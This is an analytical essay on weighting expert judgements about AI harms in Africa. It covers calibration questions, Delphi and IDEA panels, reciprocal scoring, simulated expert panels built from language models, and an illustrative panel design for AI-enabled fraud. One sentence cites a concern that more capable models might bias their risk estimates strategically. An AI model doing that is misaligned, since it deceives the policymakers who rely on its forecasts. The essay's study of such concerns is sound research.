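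The study lists a region for 211 of the experts:

| Region | Experts |
|---|---|
| North America | 91 |
| Europe | 76 |
| Asia | 17 |
| Oceania | 15 |
| Middle East | 6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 |
| Africa | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

The remaining 61 may include more Africans. Two people are too few to show whether African experts see AI risks differently, and these two may not have judged the same risks, because experts estimated severity only for subjects they said they knew. Ninety-three experts claimed expertise in fraud and scams, and 34 in environmental harm. If Africans were as rare in these groups as in the whole panel, the fraud group probably had about one and the environmental group none.

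For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures, then assuming "pragmatic" ones. The researchers averaged the answers. Without new measures, the average estimated chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information. With pragmatic measures assumed, the first figure fell to 12 per cent, but the estimated chance of catastrophic harm was still at least 5 per cent for every risk.

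The researchers warn that these averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They also found that their results matched those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but this is a loose test because an estimate of 12 per cent would match anything above 1.2 per cent.

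The scale of harm suits the world as a whole better than a small economy. For financial losses, the "severe" level stopped at $10 billion and the catastrophic level started at $100 billion, with nothing in between. Rwanda's economy produces roughly $15 billion a year, so a loss of a full year's output would have fit neither level. An African panel would need levels of harm that fit the countries it was judging.

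### Smaller panels and narrower questions

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot study published in March 2025 by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, examined how much a language model would help a criminal group with one step in a cyberattack, creating malware. The researchers gave cybersecurity experts a starting figure of 25 per cent for the group's chance of success without a model, then described five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles used to test language models. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest the model could solve.

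The team invited twenty people, and nine attended. Two left after the first hour, and the team discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question, so the published estimates for the third and fourth tasks come from only five people. Participants who agreed to be named worked for organisations such as Cisco, the French research institute Inria, and British and American government agencies. None of the organisations they named was African.

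The experts thought that early-2025 models raised the group's chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. They thought a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent. These figures are simple averages of the experts' final answers.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach to whole attacks. It breaks a risk down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes.

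A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's answers, and calculates the resulting harm. It repeats this many times to build a distribution. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the experts are weighted equally. Using one expert at a time also preserves the connections between each person's answers. Someone who expects more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing answers from different people would lose that connection.

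The experts do simple calibration exercises only as practice before they start. To check the baseline estimates, the team falsified three of 12 probabilities and sent all 12, with explanations, to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three false ones. This is weak evidence that experts can spot planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

With this method, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who understand both AI and the field in question. Where such experts are scarce, few may be able to spare the time.

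None of these studies used performance weights, although the last two followed the IDEA protocol, which allows them. In the Australian defence study described earlier, experts discussed their answers and then answered again, and the study also used performance weights. The AI studies included discussion but no calibration questions.

### Forecasters who do have scores

Forecasting tournaments can score participants because each question has a deadline and a recorded outcome. Jackson and colleagues mention ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems but has not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. Participants in their workshop thought that good generalist forecasters could sometimes match specialists, but left open whether such forecasters could judge, for example, how much a given AI capability would help at one step of a cyberattack.

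An analyst could recruit forecasters with good records instead of writing calibration questions. But skill at forecasting elections and interest rates may not transfer to AI harm, which is also the problem with borrowed calibration questions. Choosing forecasters by their records would also favour people who have had the time and opportunity to enter forecasting tournaments.

Forecasters and specialists are difficult to compare because they have rarely answered the same question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below the Delphi panel's figures. However, one of the tournaments counted only events that killed more than 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's threshold was one million deaths or equivalent harm of another kind.

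### Equal weights put the burden on recruitment

Equal weighting is attractive for an African panel because badly chosen calibration questions cannot exclude any expert's estimates. Equal weights were also more accurate than performance weights on the smallest panels in the 2026 WHO study.

A simple average gives each region influence in proportion to the number of experts it supplies. Suppose the two Africans among the 211 experts had put the chance of some harm at 60 per cent and everyone else had put it at 10 per cent. The average would be 10.5 per cent, and a reader would see no sign of the disagreement, even if the two Africans had studied that harm for years.

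Giving each of the seven named regions the same total weight would not solve this, because each African expert would then have about 45 times the influence of each North American expert, and one careless answer could shift the global result. Recruiting more African experts is the only real remedy, and for harms in Africa a separate panel would be better still.

If all five members of a separate panel overestimate a harm because they have read the same alarming report, their average will be too high, and no one will be able to tell from their answers. Calibration questions might at least have shown that the panel's ranges were too narrow.

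### What discussion changes

Discussion can remove simple mistakes before they reach the average. On the first task in the March 2025 pilot, one expert put the criminal group's chance of success at 75 per cent, while nobody else went above 35. That one answer raised the average of the seven published estimates from 28 to 35 per cent. After the discussion, the expert lowered the estimate to 30 and the average fell to just under 28. This is a considerable benefit on a small panel, where each person has a large share of the weight.

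The fourth task shows a limit of discussion. The organisers had split the experts into two groups, which saw the same material but discussed it separately.

| | First estimates | Estimates after discussion | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (three experts) | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 52% to 58% |
| Group B (two experts) | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% | 33.5% to 33% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, while the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. Group B thought real malware work is much messier than solving separate puzzles. With so few people, the gap may have arisen by chance, but anyone who had watched only one group might have mistaken its close agreement for accuracy.

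The average across both groups was 48 per cent, although nobody held that view. Murray and colleagues treat the disagreement as a useful finding because it shows that researchers next need to study whether success at puzzles predicts success in real attacks. Disagreement on an African panel could also show what to study about the harms it assesses. If half the members think voice-cloning fraud will spread through mobile-money agents and half think agents will stop it, the panel should report both views alongside the average.

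IDEA lets experts question one another directly, which helps to clear up ambiguous wording, but a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a senior official. Delphi hides panelists' names, which works well in a large international study but less well in a small national field, where panelists may recognise one another from their arguments.

A minority on a mixed international panel can also feel pressure from the summary of responses. Participants in the 2025 Delphi study saw charts of everyone's ratings and read other experts' comments before revising their answers. Most of those ratings came from North Americans and Europeans. An African expert who moved towards the majority might have learned something from its arguments, or might only have assumed that so many people were unlikely to be wrong. Asking experts to explain each revision would help to distinguish between these reasons.

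### Checking answers against each other

An analyst can find some errors in experts' estimates without knowing any true answers. If an expert gives a 10 per cent chance that Kenyans will lose more than $10 million to voice-cloning fraud next year, and a 15 per cent chance that they will lose more than $50 million, the two estimates can't both be right, because every loss above $50 million is also above $10 million. An analyst could ask many linked questions like these and give more weight to experts who contradict themselves less.

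Breaking a harm into steps provides further checks on an expert's estimates. An expert might think that half of fraud attempts reach their target, 40 per cent of those persuade the victim, and 30 per cent of the resulting payments go through. Together these imply that 6 per cent of attempts succeed. If the same expert puts the overall success rate at 20 per cent when asked directly, at least one of the four figures needs to change.

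Consistency checks take little effort and can use questions about the exact harm and country that the panel is studying. No outside group has to supply the answers. These checks may be the easiest safeguard for a small African panel to add.

Consistency checks are much weaker as a basis for weights, because consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who puts every risk at zero is consistent, and so is someone who multiplies every probability correctly from a mistaken starting point. Murray and colleagues ran a related check on a language model they used as an estimator, comparing its answers when it relied on two different hacking benchmarks. The answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The team concluded that the model was internally consistent, but they acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

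Weights based on consistency would also favour people who are comfortable with probability. An economist will notice sooner than a fraud investigator that the answers to two linked questions must be consistent, especially if the investigator is reading in a second language. Returning contradictory answers to the expert for correction makes more sense, because the investigator then keeps their influence and the panel gets the answer they meant to give.

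### Predicting what another group will say

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing true answer with another group's answer. The analyst asks each expert to predict the median estimate of a reference group, such as a panel of respected forecasters, and scores the expert on how close they come. The analyst may also ask the reference group to predict the first group's median.

Scoring experts on how well they predict another group's answer gives them a reason to think hard about questions that nobody will settle for decades, if ever. An expert who believes the other group is careful and well informed should expect its answer to be near the truth, so the best way to predict that answer is to work out the truth. A forecast about 2050, which might otherwise go unscored for a generation, can also be scored as soon as both groups have answered.

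The method is only as good as its reference group, and the malware pilot shows how much the choice of group can matter. On the fourth task, an expert who predicted an average of 35 per cent would have seemed very accurate against Group B, which settled on 33 per cent, but inaccurate against Group A, which settled on 58 per cent. Both groups consisted of cybersecurity specialists who had read the same description.

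Scoring people on how well they predict a reference group's answers is more of a problem when the group is Western and the harm occurs in Africa. Suppose two people in Kampala predict what a panel of European forecasters will say about annual losses from voice-cloning fraud in Uganda. One is a consultant who used to work in London and predicts $6 million. The other investigates fraud, has read hundreds of complaints, and predicts $15 million, expecting careful forecasters to have found the same evidence. The forecasters' median turns out to be $5 million, so the consultant gets the better score even if the true figure is $20 million.

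The investigator could give two numbers, one for their own view and one for what they expect the Europeans to say, and so disagree with the Europeans without being penalised. But the score would then measure how well each person understands European forecasters, which is a poor guide to how well they understand Ugandan fraud. The 2025 Delphi panel would have a similar problem as a reference group despite its size, because 79 per cent of its members with a known region came from North America or Europe.

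An African reference group would reduce this bias. Panels in Kenya and Uganda could predict each other's answers about a kind of fraud that affects both countries, which would avoid splitting one small pool of experts in two. The panels might still share mistakes, and reciprocal scoring would reward those mistakes. It is safer to use the scores to award small prizes that encourage effort, and to keep the weights equal.

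### Language models in place of experts

When too few human experts are available, an analyst can ask a language model to play several of them. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gave a model five roles, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst. Each simulated expert made an estimate and explained it. Another instance of the model summarised the answers without naming anyone, and the simulated experts then revised their estimates. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, but researchers can repeat the simulated version whenever new evidence arrives.

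Lorenz and Fritz also tested the method on questions with known answers. They took the published success rates of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the rest. The table gives results for the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

| Benchmark | Average error of the simulated panels | Average error from guessing the mean of the other results |
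|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 and 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 4.5 and 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 5.6 and 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

The best estimates were therefore quite accurate, but the ranges around them fell short of the classical model's standard, containing the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that nobody should read these ranges as calibrated intervals. The classical model would probably give many of these simulated experts a low statistical accuracy score, as it does many human experts.

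Most of the panels' success came from information the models already had about AI systems they could identify by name. With the names of systems and benchmarks hidden, the correlation between estimates and true results was negative on two of the three benchmarks and only 0.30 on the third. The models presumably have much less information about fraud in Lusaka or automated credit decisions in Accra. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which language models' judgements were biased towards contexts that are well represented in their training data.

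Giving a model an African role would not add the missing knowledge, and it may not add much variety. In a test on ransomware questions, simulated experts with different roles but the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after seeing the summary. Those with the same role but different models still differed by 4.4 points at the end. A panel of a Kenyan economist, a Nigerian lawyer and a Ghanaian engineer, all played by the same model, is therefore closer to one opinion than to three.

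Simulated panels' estimates also differed from those of human panels on long-range questions. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated experts to repeat the ice-sheet study that had used the classical model, but weighted the experts' answers equally. For 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels' median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets was about 65 millimetres, compared with the human panel's 120, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

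On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5 percentage points from Group A's, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. The model would have looked much worse if compared with Group B, so its agreement with Group A is weak evidence of accuracy. Reciprocal scoring has the same flaw.

Using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might bias their answers strategically, and that policymakers may trust models less than human experts even when the models forecast equally well. An African government might reasonably object to estimates of the risk to its citizens that came from a foreign company's model.

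A simulated panel can still be useful for testing questions before human experts see them. One ransomware question asked for the average amount that victims pay when they do pay. The background material gave a payment rate of 30 per cent and an average payment of $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started by multiplying the two, which gives $165,000, the average across all victims, including those who don't pay. The researchers found this mistake by reading the explanations, reworded the question, and got answers much closer to those of the human panel. Such testing can help an analyst with only six human experts avoid wasting their time on a question that would mislead most of them.

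### Stating how much nobody knows

A panelist who says "30 per cent" may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes that experts instead divide 100 per cent among evidence that a harm will happen, evidence that it will not, and ignorance.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that one side in six has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in rolling a star is 17 per cent. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 67 per cent. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know. If you counted only the sides you have seen, the probability would be one in three.

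Two invented experts on voice-cloning fraud show why this could help a panel that has few records to work from:

| | Evidence that losses will double | Evidence that they will not | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a few complaint files | 20% | 10% | 70% | 20% | 90% | 67% |
| Expert with national records | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 70% | 67% |

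The last column gives the share of the evidence that points towards doubling. This probability is the same for both experts, although one knows far more than the other. A government might act at once on the second expert's answer but respond to the first expert's by paying for better records. Lohn argues that ignorance, not randomness, is the main source of uncertainty about AI catastrophes, and that a single probability hides this.

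The approach still requires the analyst to decide whom to trust. Lohn shows how to discount an expert who is only partly reliable. If someone is 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe and 80 per cent certain that there will be none, and the analyst considers them 30 per cent reliable, those figures fall to 6 and 24 per cent, and the remaining 70 per cent is counted as ignorance. Calibration questions are one possible source for the reliability figure. Without them, an analyst may assume that people from famous universities are more reliable.

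Combining experts' judgments can also overstate the evidence for a harm if the experts share sources. Suppose each of five panelists has a Belief of 20 per cent that a harm will occur and no evidence against it. Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining independent pieces of evidence, gives the panel a Belief of 67 per cent. If all five base their Belief on the same newspaper report, however, the panel's Belief should stay at 20 per cent, because together they have no more evidence than any one of them. Members of a small research community are especially likely to share sources. The analyst should therefore ask each expert what their evidence is before combining their judgments.

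Analysts also cannot score a statement of ignorance against later events, as they can a percentile. If losses double, that does not show whether the first expert was right to claim 70 per cent ignorance. An expert could avoid being wrong by always claiming to know nothing. The figures are more useful for deciding what to find out next. If most panelists report high ignorance about the same harm, collecting records of it may improve the estimate more than changing the weights would. Those records would also provide known answers for testing experts later.

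## Where calibration questions for an African AI panel could come from

African banks, regulators and police forces publish figures that could serve as answers to calibration questions, but hardly any of these figures separate harms that involve AI from those that don't. An analyst could probably still find about 15 questions for a panel on AI-enabled fraud, though most would concern fraud in general or what some organisation will report about AI. Panels on other AI harms would have fewer figures to choose from.

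### What African organisations publish

Fraud has the best records. The Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS), which handles payments between Nigerian banks, presents national fraud figures each January. *Electronic Payment Fraud Trends in Nigeria's Banking Sector* (Ejalonibu, Obot and Nandi, 2026) uses them to put 2025 losses at ₦25.85 billion. The Ghana Association of Banks' *Insights* summarises the Bank of Ghana's yearly fraud report. SABRIC, a crime information centre set up by South African banks, publishes yearly totals for South Africa.

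Cybercrime figures are less exact. Kenya's national cyber incident team, the National KE-CIRT/CC, reports every quarter, most recently in its *Cybersecurity Report* (2026). INTERPOL surveys its African members every year, and 36 of 49 countries answered the survey for its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026).

| Publisher | Coverage | Frequency | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIBSS | Electronic payment fraud in Nigeria | Yearly, in January | One large case can dominate a year |
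| Bank of Ghana | Fraud at banks, other deposit-takers and payment companies | Yearly | Gives "value at risk", which is not the same as losses |
| SABRIC | Banking crime in South Africa | Yearly | Covers participating banks only |
| National KE-CIRT/CC | Cyber threats that monitoring systems detect in Kenya | Quarterly | Counts detections, not victims or losses |
| INTERPOL | Officials' answers about cybercrime in African countries | Yearly, in June | 89 per cent of respondents say under-reporting is a problem |

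None of the fraud totals counts AI-enabled fraud separately. Daily Investor's *Banking fraud warning for South Africans* reports SABRIC's findings for 2024 on AI-written phishing messages and early voice deepfakes, but the losses it quotes are for all digital banking fraud.

The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, do concentrate on AI. Both collect public reports of harm. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but from February 2020 to July 2026 African countries averaged about 4.2 per cent of the records in the first and 1.3 per cent in the second, according to Iradukunda's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (2026). Most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, and Iradukunda suspects that less visible harms never reach the public reports the databases depend on.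 A paper in the *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) found that American and European newspapers were the top sources for the AI Incident Database. This supports the earlier guess that records of AI harm are sparser in Africa, though it doesn't show how many harms are missing.

Counts of election disinformation appear irregularly. According to the podcast *Disinformation campaigns on the African continent*, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies in Washington used work by more than 30 organisations to count 189 campaigns in 39 countries. The count, from early 2024, does not separate campaigns that used AI. Three fact-checking groups formed the Ghana Fact-checking Coalition (2025) to monitor the country's 2024 election, and their records might show how many false items were made with AI. DW describes a study of AI disinformation around elections in Africa and Europe,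 which notes that researchers have hardly studied the subject in Africa outside election periods.

Surveys of AI use are another possible source. INTERPOL's survey found that 33 per cent of African police agencies use AI to detect threats, and the next edition may repeat the question. Household and labour surveys could supply similar questions about AI at work, as long as they use the same wording each time.

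### When the "true" answer is wrong

The classical model treats the analyst's answer as the truth. If that answer is badly measured, an expert who is right gets less weight than one who has read the analyst's faulty source.

INTERPOL's 2026 report puts losses from cybercrime in Africa at $192 million in 2024 and $484 million in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025) gives the same two figures, to the dollar, as losses linked to two police operations. The second operation ran from June to August 2025, and one Zambian investment scheme accounted for about $300 million of its total, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) then presented the figures as the "total value of cybercrime". INTERPOL's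 2026 report cites Microsoft for them, and also estimates that cybercrime did at least $5 billion of direct damage in Africa in 2025.

Suppose an analyst includes a calibration question on how much Africa lost to cybercrime in 2025 and uses $484 million as the answer. An expert whose 90 per cent range runs from $2 billion to $10 billion misses, while one who remembers the headline figure does well. With ten questions, one such miss lowers the best possible accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.31, and two can lower it to below 0.05.

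INTERPOL's best-known figure on AI has a similar problem. The 2026 report states that 55 per cent of cybercrime cases involved AI, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". Those look like answers to a survey question about how often officials see AI in cases. If 17 of the 36 countries had answered "occasionally" and three "frequently", the shares would be 47 and 8 per cent. The 55 per cent is probably a share of countries, and the share of cases could be far lower. The OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026) repeats it as a share of reported cybercrimes, which puts the claim in a database of AI incidents.

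Changes in measurement can matter more than changes in the world. These are Kenya's quarterly totals of detected cyber threats:

| Quarter | Threats detected |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 2.5 billion |
| April–June 2025 | 4.6 billion |
| July–September 2025 | 0.84 billion |
| October–December 2025 | 4.56 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 3.37 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 2.36 billion |

Sama's *Kenya Detects 4.6 Billion Cyber Threats in Three Months* (2025) reports that the first rise followed major upgrades to the monitoring systems. An expert on Kenyan fraud has no particular reason to know when the next upgrade is due. In Capital FM's *Cyber threats surge 441pc to 4.56bn on digital growth* (2026), the authority attributes the later jump partly to weak patching and criminals' use of AI, but neither seems likely to multiply the total by five in three months.

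A loosely worded question can have two answers even when the statistics are good. For 2024, the South African technology site Stuff reported 64,000 cases of digital banking fraud and losses of just over R1.4 billion. BusinessTech's *Alarm bells for anyone with banking apps on their phones* gives 97,547 incidents and R1.86 billion for the same year. Both cite SABRIC. Stuff's count may cover only one category, since it is about 65 per cent of BusinessTech's and Stuff quotes a share of 65.3 per cent. In Ghana, GhanaWeb's *Banking fraud losses hit GH¢99 million in 2024, staff involvement rises 33%* (2025) uses "losses" for what the Bank of Ghana's report calls value at risk, which may include money that nobody ultimately lost.

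The analyst can avoid many of these problems by asking what a named publisher will report under a named heading. An expert who distrusts the figure can still predict it. But the question then partly tests how well experts know the publisher, which favours those who read its reports every year.

### Four groups of candidate questions

The available questions fall into four groups, and none does well on every test of a good calibration question.

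| Group | Relevance to AI harm in Africa | Quality of measurement | Independence | Secrecy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past AI harms in Africa | High | Poor, because most harms go unrecorded | Low, because the counts rely on similar news reports | Poor |
| African AI figures due within months | High | Poor to fair | Fair, if they come from several publishers | Good |
| AI figures from elsewhere | Moderate | Fair | Fair | Good for future figures |
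| African figures from nearby fields | Moderate | Best, especially for bank fraud | Low if all concern fraud | Good for future figures |

Questions about past AI harms are close to the panel's subject, but they may mostly test whether an expert knows what journalists notice. Banks have good reasons to count stolen money carefully, but their figures are further from the subject. An expert who judges ordinary card fraud well may misjudge fraud with cloned voices, because skill in one subject carries over only partly to another.

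AI figures from outside Africa are based on fuller reporting, but they also change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years. A calibration question about the database therefore needs to specify the date on which the analyst will download a copy and count the incidents.

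An analyst who needs more calibration questions would do better to look for them in African telecommunications or health than in official figures from other continents that have nothing to do with AI. For instance, the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) gives an exact total that few people in Accra would know. A question about it could penalise African specialists for not knowing European payments, as in the earlier example of the experts from Kampala and Lisbon.

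### Answers that an AI assistant can find

The ten questions in the 2022 study of three African countries were about published figures, such as the number of Ebola cases in an outbreak. An expert could now find most such figures in seconds with an AI assistant. This is a greater risk with remote panels, because the analyst can't see what else is on an expert's screen.

For figures that already exist, the analyst needs a supervised interview, preferably in person. It also helps to calculate an answer that nobody has published. For example, anyone can download the complete AI Incident Database and count incidents by country and month. An assistant could do the same, but not during a short supervised interview.

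Future figures are safer because nobody can look them up. Supervision is useful for these questions too, because an expert could ask an AI assistant for a forecast and copy its percentiles, and the score would then measure the assistant's performance instead of the expert's. The analyst can also give every panelist the same table of past values, so that nobody gains by searching better. This would reduce the disadvantage of experts who know the subject but have never read that publisher's reports.

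Insiders are harder to deal with. Someone who works at NIBSS may know the yearly total weeks before the public does. The analyst can avoid recruiting such people, drop the question for the whole panel, or ask about a period that hasn't started.

### An illustrative design for a panel of 12

The following design is an illustration. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers and thresholds are judgement calls.

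The analyst recruits four experts each from Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa. Each group has a fraud investigator, a machine-learning engineer, a consumer lawyer and a specialist in digital payments. All 12 answer practice questions with feedback, then give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles in supervised interviews in early January 2027.

The target is the amount lost in each country in 2028 to reported fraud that used a cloned voice or an AI-made image or video. It excludes AI-written messages because reviewers can rarely tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. No one currently publishes this figure, so the study would need banks and payment companies to let reviewers read closed case files.

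The reviewers should read every case above a certain value and a random sample of the rest, because a few huge cases can make up much of the total. In Nigeria, one incident in 2024 cost ₦31.1 billion of the national total of ₦52.26 billion, according to ITEdgeNews' *Digital payment fraud losses in Nigeria drop 51%*. The result would still have a margin of error, which the analyst should publish.

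The list has 15 calibration questions. Five of them read as follows:

1. *Past AI harm in Africa.* "In the copy of the AI Incident Database downloaded on 4 January 2027, how many incidents dated 2026 took place in an African country?" Source: the AI Incident Database, with two reviewers checking each location.
2. *African AI figure due within months.* "In its next African cyberthreat report, what percentage will INTERPOL give for the answer that cybercrime cases 'frequently' involve AI?" Source: INTERPOL, probably in June 2027. The last figure was 8 per cent.
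3. *African AI figure due within months.* "Of 500 impersonation frauds that participating South African banks close between January and March 2027, in how many will reviewers find evidence of a cloned voice or an AI-made image or video?" Source: the study's own review of case files.
4. *AI figure from elsewhere.* "In the copy of the AI Incident Database downloaded on 1 July 2027, how many incidents dated January to March 2027 took place outside Africa?" Source: the AI Incident Database.
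5. *African figure from a nearby field.* "What total loss to electronic payment fraud, in billions of naira, will NIBSS report for 2026?" Source: the NIBSS presentation in January 2027. The totals for 2023 to 2025 were 17.67, 52.26 and 25.85.

The third question takes the most work to answer but is the most useful. It covers almost the same quantity as the target, and it lets the reviewers check whether their definition works before they need it for 2028. The fifth favours experts who understand the history of the figures. Without the one huge incident, Nigerian losses would have risen by about 22 per cent in 2025 instead of falling by 51 per cent. An expert who knows this should allow for another such case in the upper part of the range.

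The remaining ten questions could cover these subjects:

| Group | Questions in total | Subjects of the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI harms in Africa | 2 | AI-made items that the Ghana Fact-checking Coalition found during the 2024 election |
| African AI figures due within months | 5 | Police agencies using AI to detect threats; AI-made videos that an agreed group of fact-checkers finds before Kenya's election in August 2027; the share of African incidents in early 2027 that involve deepfakes |
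| AI figures from elsewhere | 3 | Latin America's share of the OECD monitor's incidents in early 2027; the share of non-African incidents that involve deepfakes |
| African figures from nearby fields | 5 | Fraud cases in Ghana; the average loss per digital banking incident in South Africa; digital investigations by Kenya's cyber incident team; fraud cases at UBA, a Nigerian bank |

Some of these questions depend on the Ghanaian coalition sharing its records, or on the Kenyan fact-checkers agreeing in advance on what counts as AI-made, so the analyst should prepare a few spare questions. If every pair of surprises on the list correlated at 0.1, the 15 questions would count as only about 11 independent ones by Calleo's formula, which accounts for answers being sorted into four bins.

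Judging by past publication dates, most of the answers should arrive by September 2027, so the analyst could calculate weights before 2028. For example, *Ghana's financial sector fraud cases rise 48% in 2025* (Nettey, 2026) reported the Bank of Ghana's figures for 2025 in July 2026.

### Comparing local and borrowed rankings

Seven of the 15 questions are about AI in Africa, and the other eight come from other regions or fields. The analyst can score the experts separately on each set and compare the rankings. These results are invented:

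| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on borrowed questions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Rank on local AI questions | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Spearman's correlation, the standard measure of agreement between rankings, is 0.65 here. With 12 experts, anything above about 0.59 is statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the borrowed questions seem to work. But the classical model might give most of the weight to expert A, who came eighth on the local AI questions. The correlation counts all 12 experts equally, while the pooled distribution may depend almost entirely on one or two of them.

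Testing the weights themselves is therefore more informative. The analyst calculates weights from the eight borrowed questions, uses them to pool the experts' answers to the seven local ones, and scores the result. The analyst then randomly reassigns the same 12 weights among the experts 1,000 times and scores each of those pools. If the original pool scores better than at least 950 of them, the experts who did well on the borrowed questions are probably also better at judging AI in Africa. As explained earlier, a comparison with equal weights alone would be less fair.

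Seven questions and 12 experts are too few for a sensitive test, so the borrowed weights could easily fail it even if some skill carries over. Researchers need about 85 experts to detect a correlation of 0.3, which would take about seven panels of this size answering the same questions.

### When to use equal weights

The analyst should fix the rules before the first answer arrives, since the answers come in over many months and it would be tempting to adjust the rules along the way. In this design, the panel's main estimate uses equal weights if any of the following happens:

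- Fewer than two experts have an accuracy score above 0.05 on the full list.
- Fewer than ten questions have usable answers.
- The borrowed weights fail the test against random weights, or make the pool clearly less accurate than equal weights on the local AI questions.
- Removing a single question gives most of the weight to a different expert.

Otherwise, the analyst uses performance weights based on all 15 questions. If only the seven local AI questions seem to produce good weights, the analyst still uses equal weights, because seven questions are too few to rely on.

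These rules would often lead to equal weights. In the 2026 WHO study, about 11 per cent of scores passed the 0.05 threshold. If each of the 12 experts independently had that chance of passing, fewer than two would pass about 61 per cent of the time. At the 26 per cent rate in the 49 earlier studies, this would happen 14 per cent of the time. Training with feedback may therefore do more to make performance weights usable than any change to the weighting.

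A question should be dropped only for reasons unrelated to the experts' answers. If INTERPOL changes its survey options, for example, someone who hasn't seen the experts' percentiles should decide whether the question still makes sense.

### What to publish

Readers need the exact wording of every question, its answer, its source, the date of the copy used and any later revision. When a publisher corrects a figure, the analyst should recalculate the weights and report whether the estimate changes. A list of dropped questions, with reasons, would show whether the analyst had favoured a particular result.

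The study should publish the equally weighted and performance-weighted estimates side by side, whichever one the rules select. It should also publish each expert's percentiles, scores and weights under a code, so that others can try different cut-offs. With only four experts per country, listing a profession next to each code would identify people. The analyst could leave out professions or give them only for the panel as a whole. The analyst should also explain this risk before the experts agree to take part.

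The results should also show how much weight the experts from each of the three countries received. If the Ghanaian experts together have 2 per cent of the weight, readers should know that the estimate for Ghana comes almost entirely from Nigerians and South Africans.

### Harms these questions cannot reach

The design suits fraud because fraud is frequent, causes losses that can be measured in money, and leaves records. Wrongful refusals of credit may be just as common, but most people who are refused never learn why. The banks' figures omit losses among people who borrow from unlicensed lenders or never report a theft, so even a perfect forecast of reported losses would miss these.

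Calibration questions are much less able to test how well experts judge unprecedented catastrophes. Iradukunda lists extreme manipulation, increased armed conflict and more repressive authoritarianism among the risks that AI poses to Africans, and cites a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used several leading AI models to plan attacks and design weapons. An analyst could ask experts how many attacks the group will carry out next year, but could not check their estimates of the chance that AI will help such a group build a biological weapon against any published figure. Scores on 15 questions about fraud and incident counts are almost no guide to how well experts judge a risk that rare.
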